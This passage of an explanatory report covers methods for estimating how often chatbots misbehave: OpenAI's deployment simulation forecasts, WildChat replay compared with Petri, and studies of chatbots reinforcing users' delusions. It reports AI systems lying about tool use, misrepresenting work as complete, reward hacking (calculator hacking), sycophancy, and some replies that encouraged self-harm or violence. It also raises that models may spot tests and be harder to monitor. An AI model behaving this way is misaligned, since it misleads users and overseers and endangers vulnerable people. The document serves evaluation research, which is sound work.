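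Training a program to distinguish real conversations from staged ones can avoid the need for categories. If the program is trained on equal numbers of both and assigns a conversation the probability *d* of being real, the importance weight is *d*/(1 − *d*). This works only if the two sets overlap. In the Google study of shopping assistants, the trained discriminator assigned simulated conversations an average probability of 0.4% of being human. Suppose it assigned this probability to 99 of 100 simulated conversations and 50% to the other one. That one conversation would have more than twice the weight of the other 99 combined, and the effective sample size would be about 2.

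Even perfect weights leave errors from the simulated user, the tested system and the grader in place.

### Correcting many cheap results with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, can correct such errors if the researcher has some trustworthy results as well. It combines a large number of cheap results with a small number of cases that have both a cheap result and a human one. For a failure rate, the estimate is

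$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j - f_j\right)$$

Here *f* is the cheap result and *y* is the human result, each 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The first term is the failure rate in the *N* cheap results. The second term is the average difference between the human and cheap results in the *n* cases that have both, and it removes the cheap method's average error.

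Suppose a language model grades 10,000 randomly chosen real replies and flags 6% as failures. People and the model then both grade another 500 random replies. The model flags 30 of these (6%). People confirm 19 of them and find one failure the model missed, for a total of 20 (4%). The model's rate is therefore 2 percentage points too high on these replies, and subtracting 2 points from the 6% for the 10,000 replies gives a final estimate of 4%. Its standard error is about 0.73 points, compared with 0.88 for the 500 human grades alone. Without the model, people would have had to grade about 730 replies to reach the same precision.

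The gain depends on how well the machine grades match the human ones, case by case. If the model had raised 14 false alarms and missed four failures, the totals would have been the same, but the standard error would have been 0.88 points and the 10,000 machine grades would have added nothing. A later version of the method gives the machine grades less weight when they are poor, so they can't make a large study noticeably worse.

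The same method can combine simulated and real users, with *f* as the result of a simulated conversation and *y* as the result when a person works through the same scenario. If the researcher has very many simulated results and weights them optimally, *n* human conversations give about as precise an estimate as *n*/(1 − ρ²) would alone, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and human results. For tutoring in SimulatorArena, the best correlation across single conversations was 0.36. If this rank correlation is treated as an ordinary one, 100 human conversations would give about as precise an estimate as 115 would alone. In the trial of health advice, simulated patients' scores did not help predict which conditions people would name, so adding them would not improve the estimate. Machine grading of real conversations seems a more promising use of the method than simulated users, at least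 with the simulators studied so far.

The correction is valid only under certain conditions:

- The human-graded cases must be a random sample from the target population, or the researcher must know how likely each case was to be chosen and weight it accordingly. Picking 500 interesting conversations would produce the wrong correction.
- The human grades must be right. If people disagree about harmful advice as much as the two assistants of Kirgis and colleagues did, the method corrects the machine towards an unreliable standard.
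- The researcher must not have used the same 500 cases to improve the grader or the simulator. It would then look more accurate on them than on the rest, and the correction would be too small.
- The human-graded sample must contain enough failures. At a true rate of 0.08%, 500 random replies contain no failure at all about two times in three.

For rare behaviours, people can check all the replies that the machine flagged and only a sample of the others. If the machine flagged 600 replies out of 10,000, they might also check 500 of the 9,400 unflagged ones. Each of those 500 then represents about 19 replies, so finding one failure that the machine missed would raise the estimate by almost 0.2 percentage points, more than twice the prevalence in the worked example.

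The first condition is the hardest for outsiders to meet, because they can't draw a random sample of today's ChatGPT conversations. If they take their human-graded sample from WildChat, the corrected estimate applies to the people who used a free chatbot on Hugging Face in 2023 and 2024.

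## Replaying real conversations to predict failure rates

A developer that has its users' real conversations can test a new model by removing the chatbot's last reply from a conversation and having the new model write a different one. If the developer does this before release, it can predict how often the new model will misbehave, then check the prediction once people are using it. OpenAI tried this method, called deployment simulation, in a study by Williams and colleagues. OpenAI checked its predictions against real traffic, whereas the earlier comparisons of simulated and human users relied on paid participants.

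### From a sample of conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Sample prefixes. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent traffic to the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which makes up the prefix, and remove everything after it.
2. Generate new replies. The new model answers each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
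3. Look for new failures. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Freeze the graders and forecasts. The researchers add any new kind of failure to their list and fix the instructions for the language model that grades it. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. Compare after release. The same graders count the same failures in real traffic to the new model.

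Drawing prefixes at random supplies the weights in the prevalence formula, so nobody has to define kinds of conversation or estimate their shares. The users' messages are also real, and GPT-5.2 mistook replayed conversations for tests about as rarely as it did ordinary ones.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases: 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They come from the restricted population described at the start, which excludes temporary chats, the API and conversations with attached files, among other things. GPT-5 graded the last reply in each conversation for 20 categories of failure. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and nine are kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the output of a tool or claiming to be working in the background. For the misaligned behaviours,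 the grader also read the model's reasoning.

Each forecast needs traffic to an earlier model, so the four releases allow three forecasts. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, and fixed only those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

### Predicting whether failures rise or fall

OpenAI normally compares models before release on Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models gave bad replies. It publishes the scores in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Williams and colleagues compared Challenging Prompts with deployment simulation to see which of the two better predicted rises and falls in real failure rates. They could make the comparison in 27 cases, covering nine categories of disallowed content for each of the three new models.

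In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of these 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, little better than guessing. Across all 20 categories, the simulation got 84% of the large changes right.

The simulation's lead of 12 to 7 comes from five cases in which only the simulation was right, three of which concern extremism. None of the models had produced an extremist reply on Challenging Prompts, so the test couldn't predict any change, and the researchers counted it as wrong each time. The simulation predicted the changes, but its estimates moved by only 0.5 or 0.6 replies per 100,000. If each replay covered about 200,000 conversations, as the sample sizes suggest, each of these predictions depended on a difference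 of about one reply. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

### Predicting the rates themselves

A developer deciding whether to release a model also wants to know how common each failure will be. Williams and colleagues evaluate forecasts of failure rates by their multiplicative error, the larger of the predicted and actual rates divided by the smaller. If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 20 and 5 in 100,000 both have an error of 2×. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the study, gives a median error of 1.5× but says the worst errors can be about ten times larger.

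Here are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

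The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by half, but that rate rose.

Over all 60 combinations of category and new model, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some failures are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate strongly with the actual rates, even a forecast that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the paper's figures is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5× for both. The simulation came within a factor of two of the actual rate in 15 of the 20 categories, and GPT-5.2's rates did so in 13.

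Williams and colleagues had registered in advance a formal test of whether the simulation would beat the no-change forecast. They scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood per reply:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)}{N}$$

Here *p* is the forecast rate, and *K* is the number of failures among *N* real replies. The loss is lowest when the forecast equals the observed rate. The researchers averaged the difference between the two forecasts' losses across the 20 categories. They then calculated how often an average at least as favourable to the simulation would occur if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative.

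The test gave p = 0.66, which does not support the claim that the simulation is better. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 categories but a slightly higher average loss. The loss gives common failures a lot of weight, so a few categories decide the result. The simulation's biggest disadvantage was on fabricated facts, and its advantage on lying about tools was almost as large. Without the fabricated facts category, it would have had the lower average loss.

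The simulation did better against the no-change forecast where rates changed more. By multiplicative error, it beat that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Developers can't use this to decide which forecast to trust, because they don't know before release which rates will change. Still, of the two forecasts, only the simulation can indicate that a rate may change.

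The simulation did better in the comparison with Challenging Prompts, coming closer to the real rate in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). To convert scores on that test into real rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models, which is very few points for a fit. For example, GPT-5.4 made no errors on the prompts about non-violent crime, and the line predicted a real rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. The researchers don't treat the simulation's better result as confirmation, because they had corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. The correction made the difference between the two methods smaller.

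The researchers registered two sets of forecasts for GPT-5.4. They registered the first on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered the second set on 20 April, a day before they looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore could not influence the second set, but OpenAI did not have it when it decided to release the model. Neither set clearly beat the no-change forecast (p = 0.64 for the first and 0.20 for the second).

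The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% success rate on large changes (12 out of 13) but leaves out the comparison with the previous model's rates, so a reader could easily conclude that the simulation beat every alternative.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation but behaves as though it had run a search, so a user may think the answer comes from a web page. OpenAI classes this as a form of reward hacking. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic during the period they studied.

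An audit of a simulated release of GPT-5.1 found calculator hacking. OpenAI could have known about the problem before users encountered it if it had used this method at the time. The replayed conversations came from GPT-5 users and didn't need to contain the failure, because GPT-5.1 produced it in its own replies. A test set built from past failures would have had no prompts designed to catch it.

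The audit of real traffic found no new kind of failure in GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues calculate that it would almost certainly have found any that occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, or about 20 times in their 700,000 conversations. This assumes that the audit never misses a kind of failure that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for that is that the audit found calculator hacking, but this was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, so the audit could still miss a subtler failure with ten cases.

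Calculator hacking also produced the largest forecasting error. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Chance can't explain the gap, because 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the actual rate, while the forecast rate implies only three or four. A developer relying on the forecast would have thought the problem had almost disappeared, when in fact the rate had tripled.

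### Replay software and changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't work like the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the researchers sampled them. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If *r*(5.4 → 5.2) is the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, then

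$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual rate}} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{\text{actual rate}}$$

The first ratio compares the same model in the same software on old and new prefixes, so it shows the effect of the changed conversations. The second compares the same model on the same kind of traffic inside and outside the replay, so it shows the effect of the software.

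The software caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. Williams and colleagues consider this encouraging because repairing software is easier than predicting what users will ask. They have since corrected the difference they think caused the most error, but they report no new ChatGPT forecasts to show how much this helped.

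Fixing the software can make a forecast worse. If old prefixes halve the predicted failure rate and faulty software doubles it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is right. Fixing only the software would then leave the prediction at half the true rate.

### Drift in usage

ChatGPT's failure rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. For the categories that varied most, however, Williams and colleagues found that changing the model made the larger difference.

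For the GPT-5.4 forecast, the researchers used prefixes from 11 December to 31 January and measured the outcome from 12 to 26 March. They chose a long window to cover more kinds of conversation and even out seasonal effects. In hindsight, they think the most recent traffic might have been better.

The latest traffic still comes from users of the old model. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, people will start asking for it, and old conversations won't contain those requests. News events, new connections to other services and changes to privacy settings can also change the mix of conversations. The four models in the study are closely related, so the error may exceed 2.5× when a new model differs more from its predecessor. Staged tests become outdated in the same way, but their scenarios are usually undated, so readers can't judge how old they are.

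### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't draw prefixes from ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new last replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real traffic. The average multiplicative error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models had the lower rate of a given failure, compared with 50% for guessing.

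These results are good, given that the conversations are two or three years old and differ so much from ChatGPT traffic. Many failures probably depend more on the model than on the precise mix of topics. For example, GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often when replying to WildChat prefixes as it did in real traffic, although the chatbots that first answered those users had never done it.

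The companion post by Sheahan and Carroll reports less favourable figures from the same kind of test. The correlation between WildChat and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11, so a WildChat estimate of 10 per 100,000 could correspond to a real rate of 1 or 100 per 100,000. For misaligned behaviour, the average error was 3.6×, compared with 2.5× in the paper.

The two sets of figures differ mainly because the post includes two more models, o3 and GPT-5. It also uses 19 categories instead of 20, adding biological risks and leaving out the model's stated awareness of being tested and sexual content involving minors.

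WildChat was much worse at predicting failures in agentic work, where a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll place six of their categories in this group, including fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and report that prediction errors were about 37 times as large for these as for the others. They must have calculated that ratio differently from the average error of 3.6×, because the average covers eight categories, including these six. They don't reconcile the two numbers, so their post shows that agentic failures are harder to predict but not by how much.

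Outside researchers also can't read the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders could. When the graders saw only the replies and tool use, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5× to 3.1× in the paper and from 3.6× to 4.0× in the post. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, the worst affected category, which makes sense because a confident reply looks the same whether or not the reasoning included doubts.

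An outsider's errors would probably be even larger. OpenAI generated its WildChat replies with the safety systems that surround the model in ChatGPT, while outsiders would have to use the API. They would also need their own graders, whose thresholds might differ from OpenAI's. But WildChat prefixes are probably better than invented ones for comparing two models with the same grader.

### The comparison with Petri

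Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat replay with Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations of several turns to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception, help with misuse, resistance to oversight or attempts at self-preservation. Petri's scenarios are deliberately extreme, while most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary.

Fifteen models from four companies answered 10,000 WildChat prompts through their APIs. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. It had no list of what to look for, because companies differ in what they allow. The Petri scores came from a published chart, and eleven models appeared in both sets. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on which model ranked higher in 53 of the 55 pairs.

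One explanation is that a model's general tendency to behave well or badly affects what it does in both ordinary conversations and extreme situations. If so, researchers could learn something about dangerous behaviour from everyday prompts. The other explanation, which Sheahan and Carroll call more cautious, is that Petri's overall score depends largely on common failures, such as false statements or excessive compliance, which also happen in its scenarios. Both tests would then measure general quality, and neither would show how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

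Much of this agreement could also come from models improving over time. Scores on both tests followed similar trends from older to newer models, and any two measures that improve with each release will rank the models similarly. Comparing models released in the same month would be more informative. Sheahan and Carroll also had to identify some of the models on the Petri chart from their release dates.

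The judge may favour OpenAI's models because OpenAI trained it too. Sheahan and Carroll raise this possibility themselves. They repeated the grading with o3 and got almost the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so it could share the bias.

For staged conversations, the result suggests that an artificial test can rank very different models plausibly. It doesn't show that either test gives accurate failure rates, and nobody checked the results for the other companies' models against those models' real traffic.

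### Use of the method since GPT-5.4

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports very different rates from the two kinds of test. GPT-5.5 gave disallowed replies to 17.8% of the harassment prompts in Challenging Prompts. From replayed conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of the model's replies in ChatGPT would break the harassment policy, a rate about 300 times lower. The estimate covers the model alone, and OpenAI expects other safeguards to make the real rate even lower. With GPT-5.4, however, harassment was more common in real traffic (63.4 per 100,000) than the simulation had predicted (36.5).

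The system card calls the method "still experimental" and says that some estimates have significant biases. The figures on fabricated facts may also be unreliable, because OpenAI removes personal details from conversations before replaying them and suspects that this makes the grader flag some accurate replies.

OpenAI has since extended replay to coding agents, which can make hundreds of tool calls in a single task. An unreleased model can't safely repeat these calls on live systems, so another language model simulates the responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, its coding product. They showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of each task and asked which was real. With a basic tool simulator, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from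 guessing, when the simulator also had the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

This shows only that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell them apart with the instructions it had. A model trained for the task might do much better, as in the Google study of shopping assistants. OpenAI's later statement, *How we measure alignment*, warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal that a replayed task is artificial and change the model's behaviour. It adds that developers have to keep checking whether replay still predicts live use as models get better at spotting such signs.

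The same statement also compares conventional tests with real use. Models that often reasoned about oversight respected warnings more in production than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production. This fits the results from simulated users, which were also more reliable for ranking systems than for measuring rates.

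According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, released in September 2026. Astra drew about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. If this means that graders learn less from Astra's reasoning, they will miss more misbehaviour, which could explain part of the apparent improvement.

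### What a single new reply leaves out

Deployment simulation generates only one reply per conversation. The earlier replies in the prefix come from the old model, and no user responds to the new model's reply. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. Results from old prefixes and from GPT-5.4's prefixes, which contain its own earlier replies, differed by at most 2.5×, which suggests that the old model's replies do limited harm. But all of these figures concern failures that a grader can recognise in a single reply.

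Other failures can be detected only from what happens next. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models search ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, then look for a cause in the chatbot's behaviour. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models.

In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, without making clear whether it should clear some cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote one that removed whole rows, and the user discovered the problem only after running it and losing all their data. In another case, ChatGPT ended eight consecutive replies with the same offer of more help. Any one of these offers would look harmless to a grader, but the repetition was annoying. A grader who considers only the latest reply could also miss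 a chatbot slowly drawing someone into a false belief.

### One company checking itself

OpenAI supplied the conversations, the models, the graders and the researchers. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated the work, and no other developer seems to have published comparable forecasts with their outcomes. Outsiders can repeat the WildChat part, but only OpenAI can compare the results with its traffic. Selective reporting is less of a worry because the company published unfavourable results, including the failed comparison with the previous rates and the 21-fold error.

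The graders are a more serious limitation. The same graders produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so the study shows how well OpenAI can predict its graders' counts, which may differ from the true number of failures. Shared errors can make the forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose the grader for hate wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. This adds about 10 cases per 100,000 to both the forecast of 25.1 and the outcome of 39.0. Without those cases, the forecast would be about 15 and the outcome about 29, an error of 1.9× instead of the reported 1.6×. An independent check would need human grades for a random sample of the replies.

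The method can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Something that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then weighting the results to match normal traffic. This reduces the number of replies needed, but researchers have to know in advance which conversations are risky. Replaying also can't find a catastrophe that depends on a request nobody has made yet, so OpenAI still relies on people and models that deliberately try to provoke such failures.

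## Delusion-reinforcing replies measured in simulations, donated chats and provider traffic

Researchers have measured how often chatbots reinforce delusions in simulated conversations, in chats donated by people who came to harm, and in chatbot providers' own traffic. The published figures range from less than 0.1% to more than 80%. Most of them can all be right, because they are based on different people and different measures.

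A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. Psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking. "AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a recognised diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) instead uses "AI-associated psychosis" for symptoms that begin or get worse alongside intensive or prolonged chatbot use. According to that paper, most reported cases start with harmless everyday use and drift gradually.

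### One persona, 18 cases and 30 personas

In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) studied how the earlier conversation affects a chatbot's response to delusional beliefs. They gave the models the history of a single simulated conversation and coded 200 test items by hand, according to *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) adds that the study covered only five models and that the delusion was not about the AI itself.

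A study with one persona can show that different models respond differently to the same user, or that a model's replies change as the conversation goes on. But it can't show how much the result depends on who the user is, because it has no other persona for comparison.

The MIT study *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) used 18 reported cases to build more than 2,000 scenarios, or over 110 per case. The cases cover addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide, an average of only about three for each. In one, a 76-year-old retiree with cognitive impairment took a Meta chatbot for a real woman, set off to meet her, fell and later died. A hundred variations on his story can show more about how chatbots respond to men like him, but nothing about how they respond to people whose delusions develop differently.

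In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) used more varied personas. They collected 40 case reports from news articles, court documents and personal accounts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 recombine their features into 30 personas. Each persona has one of three kinds of delusion: a belief that the AI is sentient or godlike, a belief that the user has a spiritual mission, or a belief tied to emotional dependence on the AI. A Qwen model played the user for 16 turns. The simulated user began with casual talk, became increasingly distressed, and mentioned self-harm, suicide or hurting others in the last four turns.

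The researchers also ran a matching version of each conversation in which the same persona was just as distressed but had no delusion. With six chatbots and several sets of instructions for them, this came to 4,200 conversations. A language model graded every reply, and its safety grades agreed well with those of human annotators.

In the delusional conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. The rate stayed below 6% for every model when the conversation contained no delusion.

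The matched conversations also helped to explain the failures. When the researchers asked the models to assess the user's distress, the models identified it about as often with a delusion as without one, but some failed to act on it. In the last four turns, OLMo-3-7B, an open model, suggested professional or other support at least once in 66% of the conversations without a delusion and in 22% of those with one. Per reply, the figures were 37.2% and 8.3%.

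These results support claims about differences between models, and about the effect of a delusion when the rest of the scenario stays the same. They don't show how often any of the models confirms real users' delusions. Aquilina and colleagues also point out that their simulated users' messages are still more stylised than real chats, and that the study doesn't include delusions of persecution, for example.

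### Why more conversations do not help

Suppose 10% of people with delusions have some habit that makes a chatbot much more likely to agree with them, such as presenting the delusion as a novel they are writing. If a study draws its people at random, the chance that none of them has the habit is 0.9 multiplied by itself once per person:

| People in the study | Chance that nobody has the habit |
|---|---|
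| 1 | 90% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 30 | 4% |

Running each persona a hundred times does not change these chances and adds little precision. If results for the same persona have a correlation of 0.3, the design-effect formula implies that even an unlimited number of conversations with 30 personas gives no more precision than 100 independent conversations.

Real studies support weaker generalisations than the table suggests, because they don't choose their people at random. The 30 personas come from published cases, and one language model wrote them all, so they may vary less than 30 strangers would. Aquilina and colleagues allowed for the resemblance between conversations with the same persona in their statistical tests. This makes their comparisons more trustworthy for personas of this sort, but it doesn't show how chatbots would respond to other kinds of people.

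In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from the posts of 1,166 Reddit users. Each had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling detached from reality. GPT-5-nano was given five of a person's posts, then imitated that person for 34 turns in conversation with GPT-5, a Llama model or a Qwen model. Over the conversation, the simulated users' language became more and more like that of the forums. For simulated users based on people who posted about cooking or engineering, this similarity stayed stable or fell.

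This sample includes far more people but represents each in very little detail. Some of the forums concern depersonalisation and daydreaming, so many of the posters may never have had a delusion. The researchers checked that each simulated user wrote more like the person it was modelled on than like a random other person, but they could not check whether the real person would have reacted to a chatbot in the same way. The rising scores measure what GPT-5-nano wrote, and two language models may build on a theme together in a way that a person would not. Shimgekar and colleagues say their findings are not clinical claims.

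### The chats of 19 people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the chat histories of 19 real users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Relatives supplied some of the histories. Many participants came from a support group, and journalists referred others after investigating their stories. The researchers excluded non-English chats, files that were hard to read, and chats without signs of delusion. One person believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Another asked for help with inventions and ended up with a theory that hair is an antenna for consciousness.

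The histories contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it is mostly GPT-4o. A Gemini model labelled each message for 28 behaviours of the user or the chatbot. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. In 37.5% of them the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient.

These chats are strong evidence that such replies occur in real use and can continue for months. They also show how chatbots treated these people at dangerous moments. Two of the researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 and 82 of them. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent thoughts, it encouraged violence in 33.3% of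 cases and discouraged it in 16.7%. (One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which is probably a slip.)

The percentages require more careful interpretation than the finding that these replies occur. Two people supplied about 48% of all the messages, while the shortest history has only 125. A rate over all messages would heavily reflect those two people, so the chart showing 70% weights participants equally. The paper's introduction reports sycophancy in more than 80% of messages, perhaps because it doesn't use the same weighting. Long conversations also dominate any count of messages. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067, and declarations of romantic interest tended to occur in conversations that then continued for much longer.

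The grader also flagged behaviours more often than people did. The researchers compared its labels with those of a majority of three human raters on ten randomly chosen messages for each behaviour, or 280 in all. The grader found the behaviour in 49 messages and the human majority found it in 25, with 19 in common. Ten messages per behaviour are too few to correct each percentage separately, but the labels may overstate how common the behaviours are, especially the rarer ones.

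### What selection on harm does to a percentage

The 70% describes the conversations of people whom the researchers included because something had gone wrong. Such a figure can be far from the average. In an invented example, a chatbot has a million users, who all receive the same number of replies. It flatters 100,000 of them in 70% of its replies and the other 900,000 in 20%, so the average user gets flattery in 25% of replies. Heavy flattery makes harm more likely, and 50 of the heavily flattered users come to harm, compared with nine of the others.

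If all 59 harmed users donate their chats, a researcher will find flattery in 62% of the replies, two and a half times the average. That figure is accurate, but it doesn't mean that heavy flattery usually ends in harm, since 99.95% of the heavily flattered users are unharmed.

The percentage of flattering replies in harmed users' donated chats could be just as high if flattery did no harm, because delusions could themselves prompt flattery. A user who announces a theory of everything invites more praise than one who asks a household question. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the chat histories of similar heavy users who did not come to harm.

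Without a comparison group of everyday chats, we can't tell how unusual the 70% sycophancy rate is. Moore and colleagues count it as sycophancy when a chatbot restates what the user has said to show understanding, which 36.3% of the chatbot messages did. Chatbots also do this in ordinary conversations, and the researchers say that their categories are not specific to delusional ones. Running the same grader on a sample of everyday chats would give a baseline. Until someone does that, the 70% is best read as a description of these 19 people's chats.

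### Replaying the donated chats

*DelusionEval* turned most of these chats into a replay test, which Moore and colleagues built as follows:

1. They cut the conversations into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages.
2. For each of 16 chatbot behaviours, they began with the tenth of windows in which it was most frequent, and went further down the list if it was rare.
3. A language model helped to pick windows that were easy to follow and showed the behaviour clearly. Eight researchers then confirmed that it was there. This left 589 different histories from 18 people.
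4. Each tested model answered every user message in a window, after reading the original conversation up to that point. Its replies never became part of the conversation.
5. GPT-5.1 graded the new replies and the original ones.

Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, so one would expect GPT-4o to produce similar results when it answered the same messages again. Instead, it did much better:

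| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Claiming a bond with the user | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |
| Discouraging harm | 25.0% | about 22% | 63.2% |

"Delusional" here covers four behaviours: endorsing a delusion, exaggerating the chatbot's abilities, presenting it as sentient and bringing in metaphysical themes. GPT-5.4's 15.6% in the last column comes mostly from metaphysical themes, which it used in 41.1% of replies in the test for them. It endorsed a delusion in only 1.2% of replies in the test for that behaviour.

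### Regression to the mean

The researchers say they expected the drop from 86.2% to 50.3% because they had deliberately chosen harmful conversations. When people choose cases for an extreme result, part of that result is usually luck, so the next measurement tends to be closer to the average. This is called regression to the mean, and it also affected the invented developer who kept only the scenarios that a chatbot had failed.

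Selecting only conversation windows with many delusional replies can produce a large drop in the rate on a rerun, even if the chatbot hasn't changed. Suppose each reply has a 50% chance of being delusional, whatever the conversation, and we have 1,000 windows of ten replies each. By chance, about 55 windows will contain eight or more delusional replies. If we keep only those windows, the rate in our test set is 82%. When the same chatbot answers the same messages again, the rate falls to about 50%.

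The example exaggerates the role of luck. In real conversations, some people and topics draw more delusional replies than others. Choosing the worst windows also selects for those people and topics, and that part of the result should persist in a rerun. The share of the 36-point drop due to luck is unknown.

Moore and colleagues give other possible causes. The replay lacked ChatGPT's system prompt and any memories of earlier conversations, and it may have included less of the current conversation. The users may have talked to versions of GPT-4o other than the November 2024 one used in the replay. About a quarter of the original replies came from unknown models, and a few came from GPT-5. The process that removed personal details sometimes inserted odd full names with professional titles, which might have made the conversation look like a test.

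If the drop is mostly regression to the mean, the 86.2% exaggerates how GPT-4o usually behaved in such conversations. If it comes mostly from the missing parts of ChatGPT, the 50.3% is too low, and the test makes chatbots look safer than they are for users.

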